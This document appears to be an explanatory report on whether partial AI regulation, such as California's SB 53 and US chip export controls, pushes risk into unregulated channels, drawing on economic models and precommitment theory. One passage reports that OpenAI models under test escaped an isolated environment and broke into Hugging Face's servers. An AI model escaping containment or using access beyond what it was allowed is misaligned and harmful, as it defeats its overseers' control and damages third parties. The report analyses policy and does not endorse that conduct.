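# Whether partial external constraints on AI developers displace risk to unconstrained channels

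## What a partial constraint is, and what it means for risk to move

A partial constraint on artificial intelligence is a rule that restricts some of the ways companies build and use AI models but not others. Most AI law is of this kind. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest general-purpose models ("frontier" models) to publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company that runs a new model only for its own engineers therefore does not have to publish a report on it.

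The act does place some requirements on internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the act exempts them from the state's public-records law. Outsiders therefore learn a fair amount about a model when customers get it, but much less about what the company did with it in the months before.

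Suppose a developer would rather not publish a report. It could drop the model, or it could keep the model in-house and use it more heavily there. In the second case, some of the risk that worried the legislature would have moved to where fewer people can see it. SB 53 probably creates little temptation to do this, because a report costs little compared with the revenue from a release. A rule that required a licence or a year of testing before release would create much more. The general question is whether risk moves when a rule covers only part of AI development, how much moves, and when the public ends up worse off than with no rule.

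### Channels, constraints and displacement

A channel is one route by which AI development or use can create risk. Examples include training a model, releasing it to the public, using it inside the company, selling it to a given customer, and publishing its parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight release). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven kinds of actor that a law can target, from chip designers through cloud providers, data suppliers and model developers to end users. A single developer operates several channels at once, so a rule can restrict it in some channels and leave others unrestricted.

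A constraint is external when someone other than the developer imposes it, such as a legislature, an export authority, or a customer through the terms of a contract. SB 53 fits this definition slightly awkwardly, because it requires each large developer to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself, with risk thresholds of its own choosing. The duty still comes from the state, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

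A constraint can be partial because it covers only some channels or only some actors, and SB 53 is partial in both ways. Its main public duty applies when a developer releases a model. The law covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

Displacement occurs when a constraint on one channel causes risky activity to rise in an unconstrained channel. Risk that was already in the unconstrained channel is a different problem. If internal use was always dangerous, a law on public release did not cause that danger, and legislators can extend the law to internal use without regretting the first version. But if the law pushed companies towards internal use, that shift is a harm the law caused, and it has to be subtracted from whatever good the law did.

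### Where risk can go

Within one company, risk can move to another stage of the work, most obviously from public release to internal use. Smaller shifts are also possible. SB 53 and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both exempt access that a third party receives mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A long evaluation phase with a few chosen partners would therefore stay outside the reporting duty, provided evaluation really was the main purpose.

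Risk can also move to another company. Customers who cannot get what they want from a developer covered by the rule may get it from one below the thresholds. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need separate legislation.

Displacement from regulated companies or places to unregulated ones is called leakage. It is easiest to trace when activity moves to another country. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but customers in China can remotely use chips located in countries such as Malaysia. Until recently, the controls applied to shipping chips and barely covered renting them out. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that data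 centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since the controls began. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

A rule needs a number or a test to decide whom it covers, and a company can sometimes change the number without reducing the danger. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to remote access. Chips now need a licence if they will go into a data centre offering Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The bureau foresaw that customers might split their orders, so the threshold applies to the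 combined capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A customer who rented 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites would apparently still stay below the threshold, though the bureau could step in with an individual notice.

The last direction in which risk can move is political, and it is the hardest to measure. A constraint gives the companies under it a reason to fight the rules, and it may give other governments one too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a presidential order of December 2025 that set up a federal task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Colorado faced suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department over its own AI act. In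 May 2026, before any court had ruled, it replaced the act with a version that the privacy group EPIC considers much weaker, though the suits may not have caused the change. Companies sometimes press for stronger rules instead. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request after an accident with its own models in the summer of 2026, although it had opposed the law.

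### When displacement cancels the gain

A constraint can displace activity and still succeed, depending on two quantities. The displacement rate, d, is the increase in activity in the unconstrained channel divided by the decrease in the constrained one. The relative harm, h, is the harm per unit of activity in the unconstrained channel divided by the harm per unit in the constrained one.

Suppose that a constraint removes 100 units of risky activity and that d is 0.4, so that 40 units reappear elsewhere. If a unit does the same harm in both places (h = 1), total harm falls by 60. If a unit does three times as much harm in the free channel (h = 3), the 40 displaced units do as much damage as 120 of the old ones, and total harm rises by 20. In general, with R for the fall in bound activity and with harm counted in units of the bound channel:

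change in total harm = −R + d × h × R = −R × (1 − d × h)

A constraint reduces total harm only if the displacement rate, d, multiplied by h is below 1. If the product is above 1, the constraint increases total harm. At a displacement rate of 0.4, the break-even value of h is 2.5.

The displacement rate d does not determine on its own whether a constraint reduces total harm. If d is 0.9, almost all the activity moves, but total harm still falls by 55 if the free channel is half as harmful. A constraint with a d of only 0.1 increases total harm if the free channel is twelve times as harmful. When activity moves to several free channels, the constraint reduces total harm only if the products of d and h for each channel add up to less than 1.

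People who agree about d may still disagree about h, and for internal use they disagree even about whether h is above or below 1. One could argue that it is below 1 because millions of people could misuse a released model, while only staff whom the company can supervise have access to an unreleased one. OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist have argued something close to the reverse. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that the future is safer when power is "broadly distributed", because more of the world can then help to build defences. If that is right, capability is more dangerous when it stays inside one company, which would put h above 1. This view also suits OpenAI commercially, because it sells access to its models.

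The rule assumes that activity which stays in the bound channel remains as harmful as before, but disclosure laws mostly aim to make that activity less harmful. Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 units remain after the constraint, and each does 5 per cent less harm. That prevents another 45 units' worth of harm, enough to turn the backfire in the example above, a rise of 20, into a fall of 25. The rule also treats harm as proportional to activity, which is doubtful for rare catastrophes, and it leaves out the benefits of whatever activity the constraint suppresses. The size of d depends mostly on how easily one channel can substitute for the other.

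### Three tests for a claim that risk moved

To say that a constraint displaced risk is to claim that activity fell in the constrained channel, that it rose in the unconstrained channel, and that the constraint caused the rise. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The chip controls blocked lawful sales of the best US chips to China, and chip rentals in Southeast Asia grew. The controls plausibly caused that growth, because Chinese companies were renting abroad the kind of hardware they could not buy at home. But demand for computing power rose almost everywhere after 2022, so some of the renting would surely have happened anyway.

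The Institute for Progress estimate is not enough to calculate d, which also depends on a guess about how much computing capacity Chinese companies would have owned and rented without export controls. Suppose they own 75 units and rent 25 abroad, so remote access makes up a quarter of the total. If they would have owned 100 units and rented none without the controls, ownership fell by 25, renting rose by 25, and d is 1. If they would have owned 400 and rented none, ownership fell by 325 and d is about 0.08, although the remote share is still a quarter.

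Smuggling does not count as displacement either, because a smuggled chip moves through the constrained channel in violation of the rule. The two are easy to confuse because the same firm can be suspected of one while doing the other. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation for possible export violations, also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

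People most often skip the causal test when harm occurs in a channel that the constraint doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit in November that accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The harm arose before release, when SB 53 requires no public report. That timing doesn't show that rules on release moved the risk into internal testing, because developers test models before release whether or not they must publish anything afterwards. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, not the effect of any rule. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes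 After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The attack would be evidence of displacement only if someone showed that OpenAI ran more tests, or riskier ones, because of a constraint on something else.

A channel that an AI statute leaves "free" may still be covered by general law. Bonta's lawsuit, for example, relies on public nuisance law and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

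A constraint can also reduce activity that it does not cover. This positive spillover appears in the accounting as a negative d. If d is −0.2 and h is 1, removing 100 units of bound activity reduces harm by 120. This can happen when the free channel depends on the bound one. A company that earns less from releases has less money to train the models that it would have used internally. It can also happen because one procedure for everything is cheaper than two. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois to work as a national standard, because developers will offer their models nationwide, including in those states.

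### The main constraints in late 2026

Five external constraints recur in the debate, but two of them, the New York and Illinois laws, were not yet in effect in December 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both. In Illinois, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

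| Constraint | Status in December 2026 | What it binds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force in part; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Models and systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service | Research and testing before that point, with an unclear boundary to internal use; military and national-security systems |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public report at release; published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; public reports on models in internal use only |
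| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public report at release; framework; registration; incident reports within 72 hours | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; qualifying research at accredited New York colleges; internal use, apart from summaries to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Public report at release; framework; yearly independent audit | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; internal use, apart from confidential summaries to the state |
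| US chip export controls | In force since October 2022; extended to remote access in November 2026 | Advanced chips for about 45 countries, for companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, and for data centres that rent them large capacity | Rentals below the threshold; commercial recommender systems |

Lawyers differ on how alike the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised, while Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses the differences, especially New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The similarities probably matter more for displacement. The three laws share the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer gains little by moving between these states. They also share a gap, since none requires the public report on a model until its release.

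The state rows could change quickly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted against strong opposition from the Trump administration. By the end of November, Congress had passed no statute to override the states. But the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what these three laws contain. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting state laws stand if they are more protective than the bill.

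## Formal models of a developer bound on one lever

The displacement rate, d, strongly affects whether a partial constraint helps. One way to learn what makes d large or small is to model what a company gains from and spends on each of its activities, limit one activity, and work out what the company would then do with the others. Economists built such models for employees and suppliers decades before anyone applied them to AI developers.

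### One company with two activities

In the classic model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an employer pays someone who divides effort among several tasks, and effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. If the employer pays more for one task, the employee does more of it and less of the rest, even though the pay for the rest hasn't changed. In one of their examples, a teacher who is offered a bonus for pupils' test scores spends more time on test practice and less on work that tests measure badly, such as encouraging curiosity.

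The model explains why many employers pay a fixed wage even where they can measure output well and their staff would respond strongly to a bonus, a practice that had puzzled economists. A bonus on the measured task can lose the employer more on other tasks than it gains on that one. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a move from models narrowly about pay to models in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments. For example, an employer can limit the tasks that compete for an employee's attention, so that effort shifts to the task the employer cares about. A regulator who limits one of a company's activities likewise shifts effort to its other activities, whether or not anyone wants more of them.

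A small example (an illustration, with invented numbers) makes the size of the flow explicit. Let x1 be the amount of public release a developer does and x2 the amount of internal use. The developer's profit is

a(x1 + x2) − x1²/2 − x2²/2 − s·x1·x2

Here a is the revenue from a unit of either activity. The squared terms are costs that make each extra unit more expensive than the last. The number s, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much doing more of one activity raises the cost of the other. It is positive if, for instance, both need the same engineers and chips.

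The developer expands each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives x1 = a − s·x2 for release and x2 = a − s·x1 for internal use. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, both activities settle at 0.667. If a law caps release at 0.2, internal use rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Release falls by 0.467 and internal use rises by 0.233, so d is 0.5, the same as s. A tax on release would give the same d. By the d-times-h rule, the cap lowers total harm as long as a unit of internal use does less than twice as much harm as a unit of release.

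The developer in this example expands internal use without evading the cap. The cap frees engineers and chips, which makes internal use cheaper to expand. Expanding it recovers a quarter of the profit the developer would otherwise have lost to the cap, which is a fairly modest motive.

If s is zero, the two activities are independent, and a cap on release leaves internal use unchanged. If s is negative, they are complements, and the cap reduces internal use. At s = −0.5, both activities start at 2 because each makes the other cheaper, and capping release at 0.2 reduces internal use to 1.1. This could describe a developer that learns from its customers how to improve the tools its own staff use.

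In the examples so far, d cannot exceed 1 because both activities earn the same revenue per unit and their costs rise equally fast. Suppose instead that the cost of internal use rises only 0.4 times as fast and each unit of internal use earns 0.6 instead of 1. With s at 0.5, the developer still starts at 0.667 of each activity, but the same cap on release now raises internal use to 1.25, and d is also 1.25. In general, d equals s divided by the steepness of costs in the uncapped activity (0.5/0.4 here). Displacement is strongest where the two activities compete for the same resources and the uncapped one can grow without becoming much more expensive. Internal use of a finished model might be like that, since running more copies takes little new engineering, but it does take chips, and a developer short of them would face steeply rising costs.

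### Why half a good rule need not be half as good

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a more general result in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy works as well as it can only if several conditions all hold. They showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, even where it is possible. So a rule that would be right as part of a complete set may be wrong when the other rules are missing.

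In the two-activity example, suppose each unit of release and each unit of internal use does 0.3 of harm to the public. A regulator who could tax both activities should charge 0.3 per unit on each, so that the developer pays for the harm it does. A regulator who can tax only release should charge 0.15, because each unit of release the tax removes adds half a unit of internal use. The best tax on release is its harm per unit multiplied by (1 − d × h). If d × h exceeds 1, the best tax is negative, so the regulator would do better to subsidise release.

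The theorem shows that even if a full set of rules would be good, part of the set may not be. It doesn't justify doing nothing until a complete rule is possible, though people sometimes cite it for that. In the example, the tax still does some good at 0.15, and only an unusually harmful or elastic unconstrained channel would push the best tax down to zero.

### A safety floor on one of two firms

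So far, the constrained and unconstrained activities have belonged to the same company. In the AI industry, however, one firm often trains a general model and another adapts it to a particular trade. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examined what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of these firms. A revised version appeared under the same title in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026).

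Laufer explains the idea with a restaurant analogy in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If a law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their large suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own quality control because they would know that the restaurants had to check the food.

The formal version has two players. The generalist builds the general model and the specialist adapts it, for example into software that summarises doctors' notes. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose. The game runs in this order:

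1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the product to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist leaves safety at that level or raises it, or drops out. If either firm drops out, both earn nothing.
5. The product goes on sale, and revenue is proportional to its final safety.

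Each firm's cost is a constant times the square of the safety it adds. If all the constants are 1 and the firms have equal shares, each firm's profit is half the final safety level minus the square of the safety it adds.

Without any rule, the specialist adds 0.25 units of safety however much the generalist has added, because at that point the marginal cost of safety equals the half unit of revenue that each extra unit brings in. The generalist adds 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

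Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, which the two firms together already exceed. The specialist must now deliver 0.49 even if the generalist adds nothing. Doing so alone would cost the specialist 0.2401 and bring in 0.245 in revenue, so it would still make a small profit and stay in the market. By adding nothing, the generalist gives up 0.005 in revenue but saves its entire cost of 0.0625. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before the rule.

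The same arithmetic gives the outcome for other floors.

| Floor | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
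| 1.00 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.40 on the generalist | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 on the generalist, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Floors on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce the product's final safety. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist, and above 0.5, the product has to be safer than it was without a rule. The drop is largest near the bottom of this range, at almost a quarter. In the report's terms, the specialist's extra safety work displaces the generalist's. At a floor of 0.38, the specialist adds 0.13 more than before and the generalist 0.25 less, so d is about 1.9. Because a unit of safety counts the same whoever supplies it, h is 1, and d times h is well above the break-even point.

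A floor of 1 on the specialist alone doubles safety, so a strict one-sided rule need not backfire. The specialist bears the entire cost and its profit drops to zero, while the generalist earns more than in any other row. A large model developer in the generalist's position would have good reason to support strict rules for its customers.

This example fixes the revenue shares at one half. For the floor of 0.49, Laufer and colleagues instead let the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit once they know the rule. The generalist then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, adds 0.245 to safety and earns 0.370. Final safety is again 0.49. The backfire can therefore occur even when the generalist still does some work on safety.

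Their Theorem 3.1 covers every game of this simple kind. As long as both firms get some of the revenue, there is a floor on the specialist, lower than the unregulated level of safety, that makes the product less safe. The proof takes four steps:

1. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, because the product has to meet it.
2. Any outcome in which the specialist does more than the floor demands was also open to the generalist before the rule. The generalist preferred something else then and still does. If safety falls, the specialist must therefore be doing the bare minimum.
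3. Among the plans that lead to the bare minimum, the generalist likes the one in which it adds least, provided the specialist still finds it worthwhile to stay in.
4. With a floor just under the unregulated level, that plan costs the generalist almost no revenue and saves it a sizeable part of its costs, so it switches.

The range of floors that backfire depends on the generalist's share of the money. At a share of 0.2, the range is 0.45 to 0.5. At a share of 0.8, it is about 0.30 to 0.5.

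Real firms also invest in product performance, which the simple game leaves out. The journal version lets both firms choose performance as well as safety, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist still backfires whenever the firms would have invested in both without a floor. The result includes cases where safety work makes performance somewhat more expensive, up to a limit they derive. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms bargained over shares under one of three bargaining rules. Floors backfired under all three, but only for a narrow set of floors, and the loss of safety was modest.

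The three US state laws that set duties for frontier developers bind generalists, and in this model a floor on the generalist alone never backfires. The EU is in a similar position until its postponed duties for high-risk systems start. A law that covers only the hospitals, banks or software firms that adapt an AI model is more worrying. The formal model fits the American laws only loosely, since they mostly require disclosure and do not set a minimum level of safety.

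### Regulation as a commitment device

In the last row of the table, the generalist has a floor of 0.5 and the specialist a floor of 1. These floors double the product's safety and raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, even though they only restrict the firms' choices.

The firms could not have reached this outcome by agreement. Suppose each promises to add 0.5. Once the generalist has added its share, the specialist can stop at 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That leaves the generalist with 0.125, less than if it had never made the promise. The generalist can foresee this, so it doesn't start. Each firm bears the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. The floors prevent the specialist from stopping early, so the generalist can safely invest.

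Laufer and colleagues describe the regulation as a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes or prevents going back on a decision. They suggest this may be why some AI companies openly ask for regulation. The table also gives a less flattering reason, which is that the generalist gains even more from a strict floor on the specialist alone. One can therefore infer little from a company's support for regulation without knowing whom the rule would bind.

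Their general result for the simple game is that floors slightly above what both firms already do will raise both firms' profits. When the game also includes performance, this result needs an extra condition. If work on safety and work on performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward both well enough, and higher floors may not raise the firms' profits. In the simulations with bargaining, mutual gains still occurred over a wider range of rules than backfires did, which is somewhat encouraging for proposals to regulate upstream and downstream firms together.

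### Races in which only some developers are bound

The generalist and the specialist are partners, but when developers are rivals, one that a rule slows down may lose to one that the rule doesn't cover. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a race in which sanctions apply only to developers who have accepted them.

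In one model, two developers compete for a prize over about 100 rounds, and in each round a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow development. A developer that ignores them advances 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. Developers in a population of 100 tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

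The results depend on how likely the disaster is. Above a risk of about 78 per cent, developers learn to be careful without any rule. Below about 33 per cent, they earn more on average if everyone rushes. Between those levels, they would all do better by being careful, but imitation leads them to rush. A rule that punishes all rushing helps in this middle range but reduces earnings when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation. But their payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race. Including it would narrow the range of risks at which rushing is worth tolerating.

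Their alternative is a pledge to be careful, which two developers can make before a race and which takes effect only if both accept. If a developer breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. Han and colleagues report that the option to pledge makes developers safer in the middle range than punishment alone does, even though a developer can refuse the pledge and rush without penalty. The option also doesn't suppress rushing where the risk is low. In the main version, a developer that was willing to pledge also rushes when its rival refuses, so the rival gets no head start. That cannot be the whole explanation, because safety was similar in a variant in which willing developers stayed careful even when their rivals refused.

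Developers in that model are bound only by choice, whereas a national law binds the developers in one country even if they object. A rough calculation with the same payoffs illustrates that case. One developer must be careful and its rival is free to rush. If the free developer is careful too, they finish together and share the prize, which is worth 50 per round to each. If it rushes, it takes the whole prize sooner, which is worth 150 per round multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Rushing therefore has the higher expected payoff as long as the risk of disaster is below about two-thirds. Above that, the free developer does best by being careful too, since a careful rival puts it under no pressure to rush.

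Had neither developer been bound, both could have ended up rushing at any level of risk, because a careful developer with a rushing rival gets almost nothing. From there, the law never makes the free developer more reckless. At high risk it makes the free developer more careful, so d is negative. At lower risk the free developer keeps rushing and now wins alone. In that case the law determines who wins and fails to prevent the danger, but it doesn't displace any risk. This distinction is easy to miss when critics say that a national rule would "hand the race" to another country. However, the calculation allows only two speeds, careful and rushed. A real developer that saw a rival held back might hire the rival's staff or take over its customers, and so grow faster.

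Other theoretical work also supports the idea that caution can spread between rivals. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, a working paper on the race to artificial general intelligence finds that a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Dziuda, one of the researchers, recommends limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

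### How much rests on the assumptions

The backfire result assumes that safety is a single number that either firm can increase. This is roughly right for some work, such as filtering out abusive replies, which the specialist can do if the generalist hasn't. It is wrong for other work. Laufer notes in his article that a downstream company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. Suppose a product is only as safe as its weaker part. If the regulator tests the finished product, the generalist can't leave the job to the specialist, because a product with an unsafe base would fail and neither firm would earn anything. But if the regulator only checks the specialist's share of the work, the product can pass with a serious flaw in the base, and the real loss of safety would be larger than in the formal model. The formal model also assumes that the specialist can't make the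 product less safe, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning, further training to adapt a model to a task, can weaken the original developer's safeguards.

Another assumption is that safer products earn more. This is plausible for software that summarises doctors' notes, since hospitals don't want errors. It is much less plausible for safeguards that stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon, because the victims are not the customers. If customers paid nothing for a kind of safety, neither firm would supply any without a rule. The unregulated level would be zero, so no floor could be set below it and the backfire could not happen. This assumption probably limits the result more than anything else in the model. The result largely doesn't apply to the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and similar laws are meant to reduce, although developers do have some commercial interest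 in avoiding a disaster linked to them.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, so a firm that misses its floor cannot profit from the product. In the example, weak enforcement can prevent a backfire, because the generalist cuts back when it can count on the specialist to comply. Consider a case where the specialist can ignore a floor of 0.4 and face an expected fine instead. If the expected fine is 0.01, the generalist only has to add 0.05 to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the expected fine is 0.0001, the generalist would have to add 0.14, which is no longer worth it, so the firms go back to what they did before the rule.

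The specialist in the model also has no choice of supplier. Laufer and colleagues think it plausible that competition among generalists would reduce the backfire, because specialists would prefer base models that leave them less safety work. The market for general models has several strong sellers, so this could matter a good deal.

Changes like these can shrink or remove the effect, but they don't establish its size in a real market. A model of this sort can show that a backfire is possible even when no one acts foolishly, and under which conditions. Laufer and colleagues call their theorems existence results and warn against reading them as observations about current AI policy. Estimating d, even in the two-activity example, would require measuring how much a developer's releases and internal work compete for the same staff and chips, and how quickly the cost of internal work rises. Those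 figures would come from inside companies and would change whenever chips became scarcer or cheaper.

Since there were few AI rules to observe, Laufer and colleagues looked for parallels elsewhere. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated its forums, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Congress then shielded online services through Section 230, partly out of concern that the two rulings would discourage companies from moderating. Because Congress acted soon after the rulings, the episode is better evidence that legislators took this incentive seriously than that companies acted on it.

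Their other parallel is Amazon, which relies on contractors for many of its deliveries. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving these contractors, and strict financial and managerial policies through which Amazon pressured them. Amazon denies liability, saying the contractor is responsible. This resembles a generalist that leaves safety to the firm below it. But the case would count as a backfire only if the roads were more dangerous than they would have been with no duties on contractors at all, and the investigators did not make that comparison.

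## Precommitment, and governments that bound one instrument of policy

Models can show how a partial constraint might displace activity, and governments' long experience with such constraints provides evidence of what happened in practice. Since the late 1980s, many countries have removed politicians' control over interest rates and the money supply while leaving them in charge of spending, taxes and public appointments. The rationale is precommitment, which means limiting one's own future choices in advance to guard against later temptation or pressure.

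### Why an actor would bind itself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can make someone a stronger bargainer. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the bet to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. The seller can see that he would refuse it, so she takes $16,000.

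Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a different reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Some promises are worth making, but whoever makes them does better to break them once other people have relied on them. A government might announce that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from living there. If people build houses there anyway, protecting the houses becomes the sensible policy. People can foresee this, so the announcement doesn't deter them from building.

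The same problem can produce inflation. Suppose a government's loss is half the square of the inflation rate, minus four times any unexpected inflation, which creates jobs for a while. (The numbers are invented, but Robert Barro and David Gordon published a model of this kind in 1983.) Once employers and workers have agreed wages, the government does best by choosing inflation of 4 per cent, whatever they expected. If they expected zero, its loss is 8 − 16 = −8, which is a gain. But they can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent and set wages to match. The inflation then creates no extra jobs, and the loss is 8. A government that could not inflate would have had a loss of zero. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed delegating monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do.

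The political theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses as his standard example of precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He also blocked their ears with wax so they could not hear the song or any order he gave under its influence. Because he really wanted to get past the Sirens, he had a reason to prevent every way the plan could fail.

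### Binding other people

Elster had compared a society adopting a constitution to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, arguing that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as political rivals or later majorities.

The correction applies more strongly to a company bound by a legislature. The company may not share the purpose of the rule, and it usually knows its own business better than the legislature does. If the rule leaves a profitable route open, the company has no reason to close it and may have a good reason to use it. The floors in Laufer and colleagues' model are an exception because both firms in the model want the regulation that holds them to a promise.

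Binding only one instrument of policy is a problem even for someone who does it sincerely. A president who can no longer order cheap credit for his supporters still wants to win the next election, and he can still use the budget to seek votes.

A government may also ignore the constraint. Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank more autonomy and made controlling inflation its only objective. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) notes that a mission from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had pressed for the reform. President Mugabe later turned to hyperinflation when he ran out of other resources to reward the army and his supporters. The harm came through the channel the law was supposed to bind, so this was non-compliance, like chip smuggling, rather than displacement.

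### Which central bank reforms lowered inflation

Acemoglu and colleagues expected such reforms to work best under moderate political constraints, because politicians there are free enough to cause high inflation but not free enough to ignore a statute. Inflation tends to be low already where courts, legislatures and voters restrain politicians, so reform cannot reduce it much. Politicians can override the new law if nothing restrains them.

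They tested this on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, including nearly all the rich democracies, most of Latin America and thirteen countries in Asia. They left out Africa, where central bank reforms were hard to identify and had mostly fallen short of real independence. They coded reform as 0 until a country passed a major law increasing its central bank's independence, and as 1 in every later year. Forty of the countries passed such a law.

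They measured political constraints with a rating, from 1 to 7, of how far a country's constitution limits its executive. They averaged each country's rating over 1972–2004 and put every country within one standard deviation of the mean into a medium group, which gave 8 countries with weak constraints, 25 with medium and 19 with strong. They then compared each country before and after its reform, controlling for changes that affected all countries in the same year, such as the worldwide fall in inflation.

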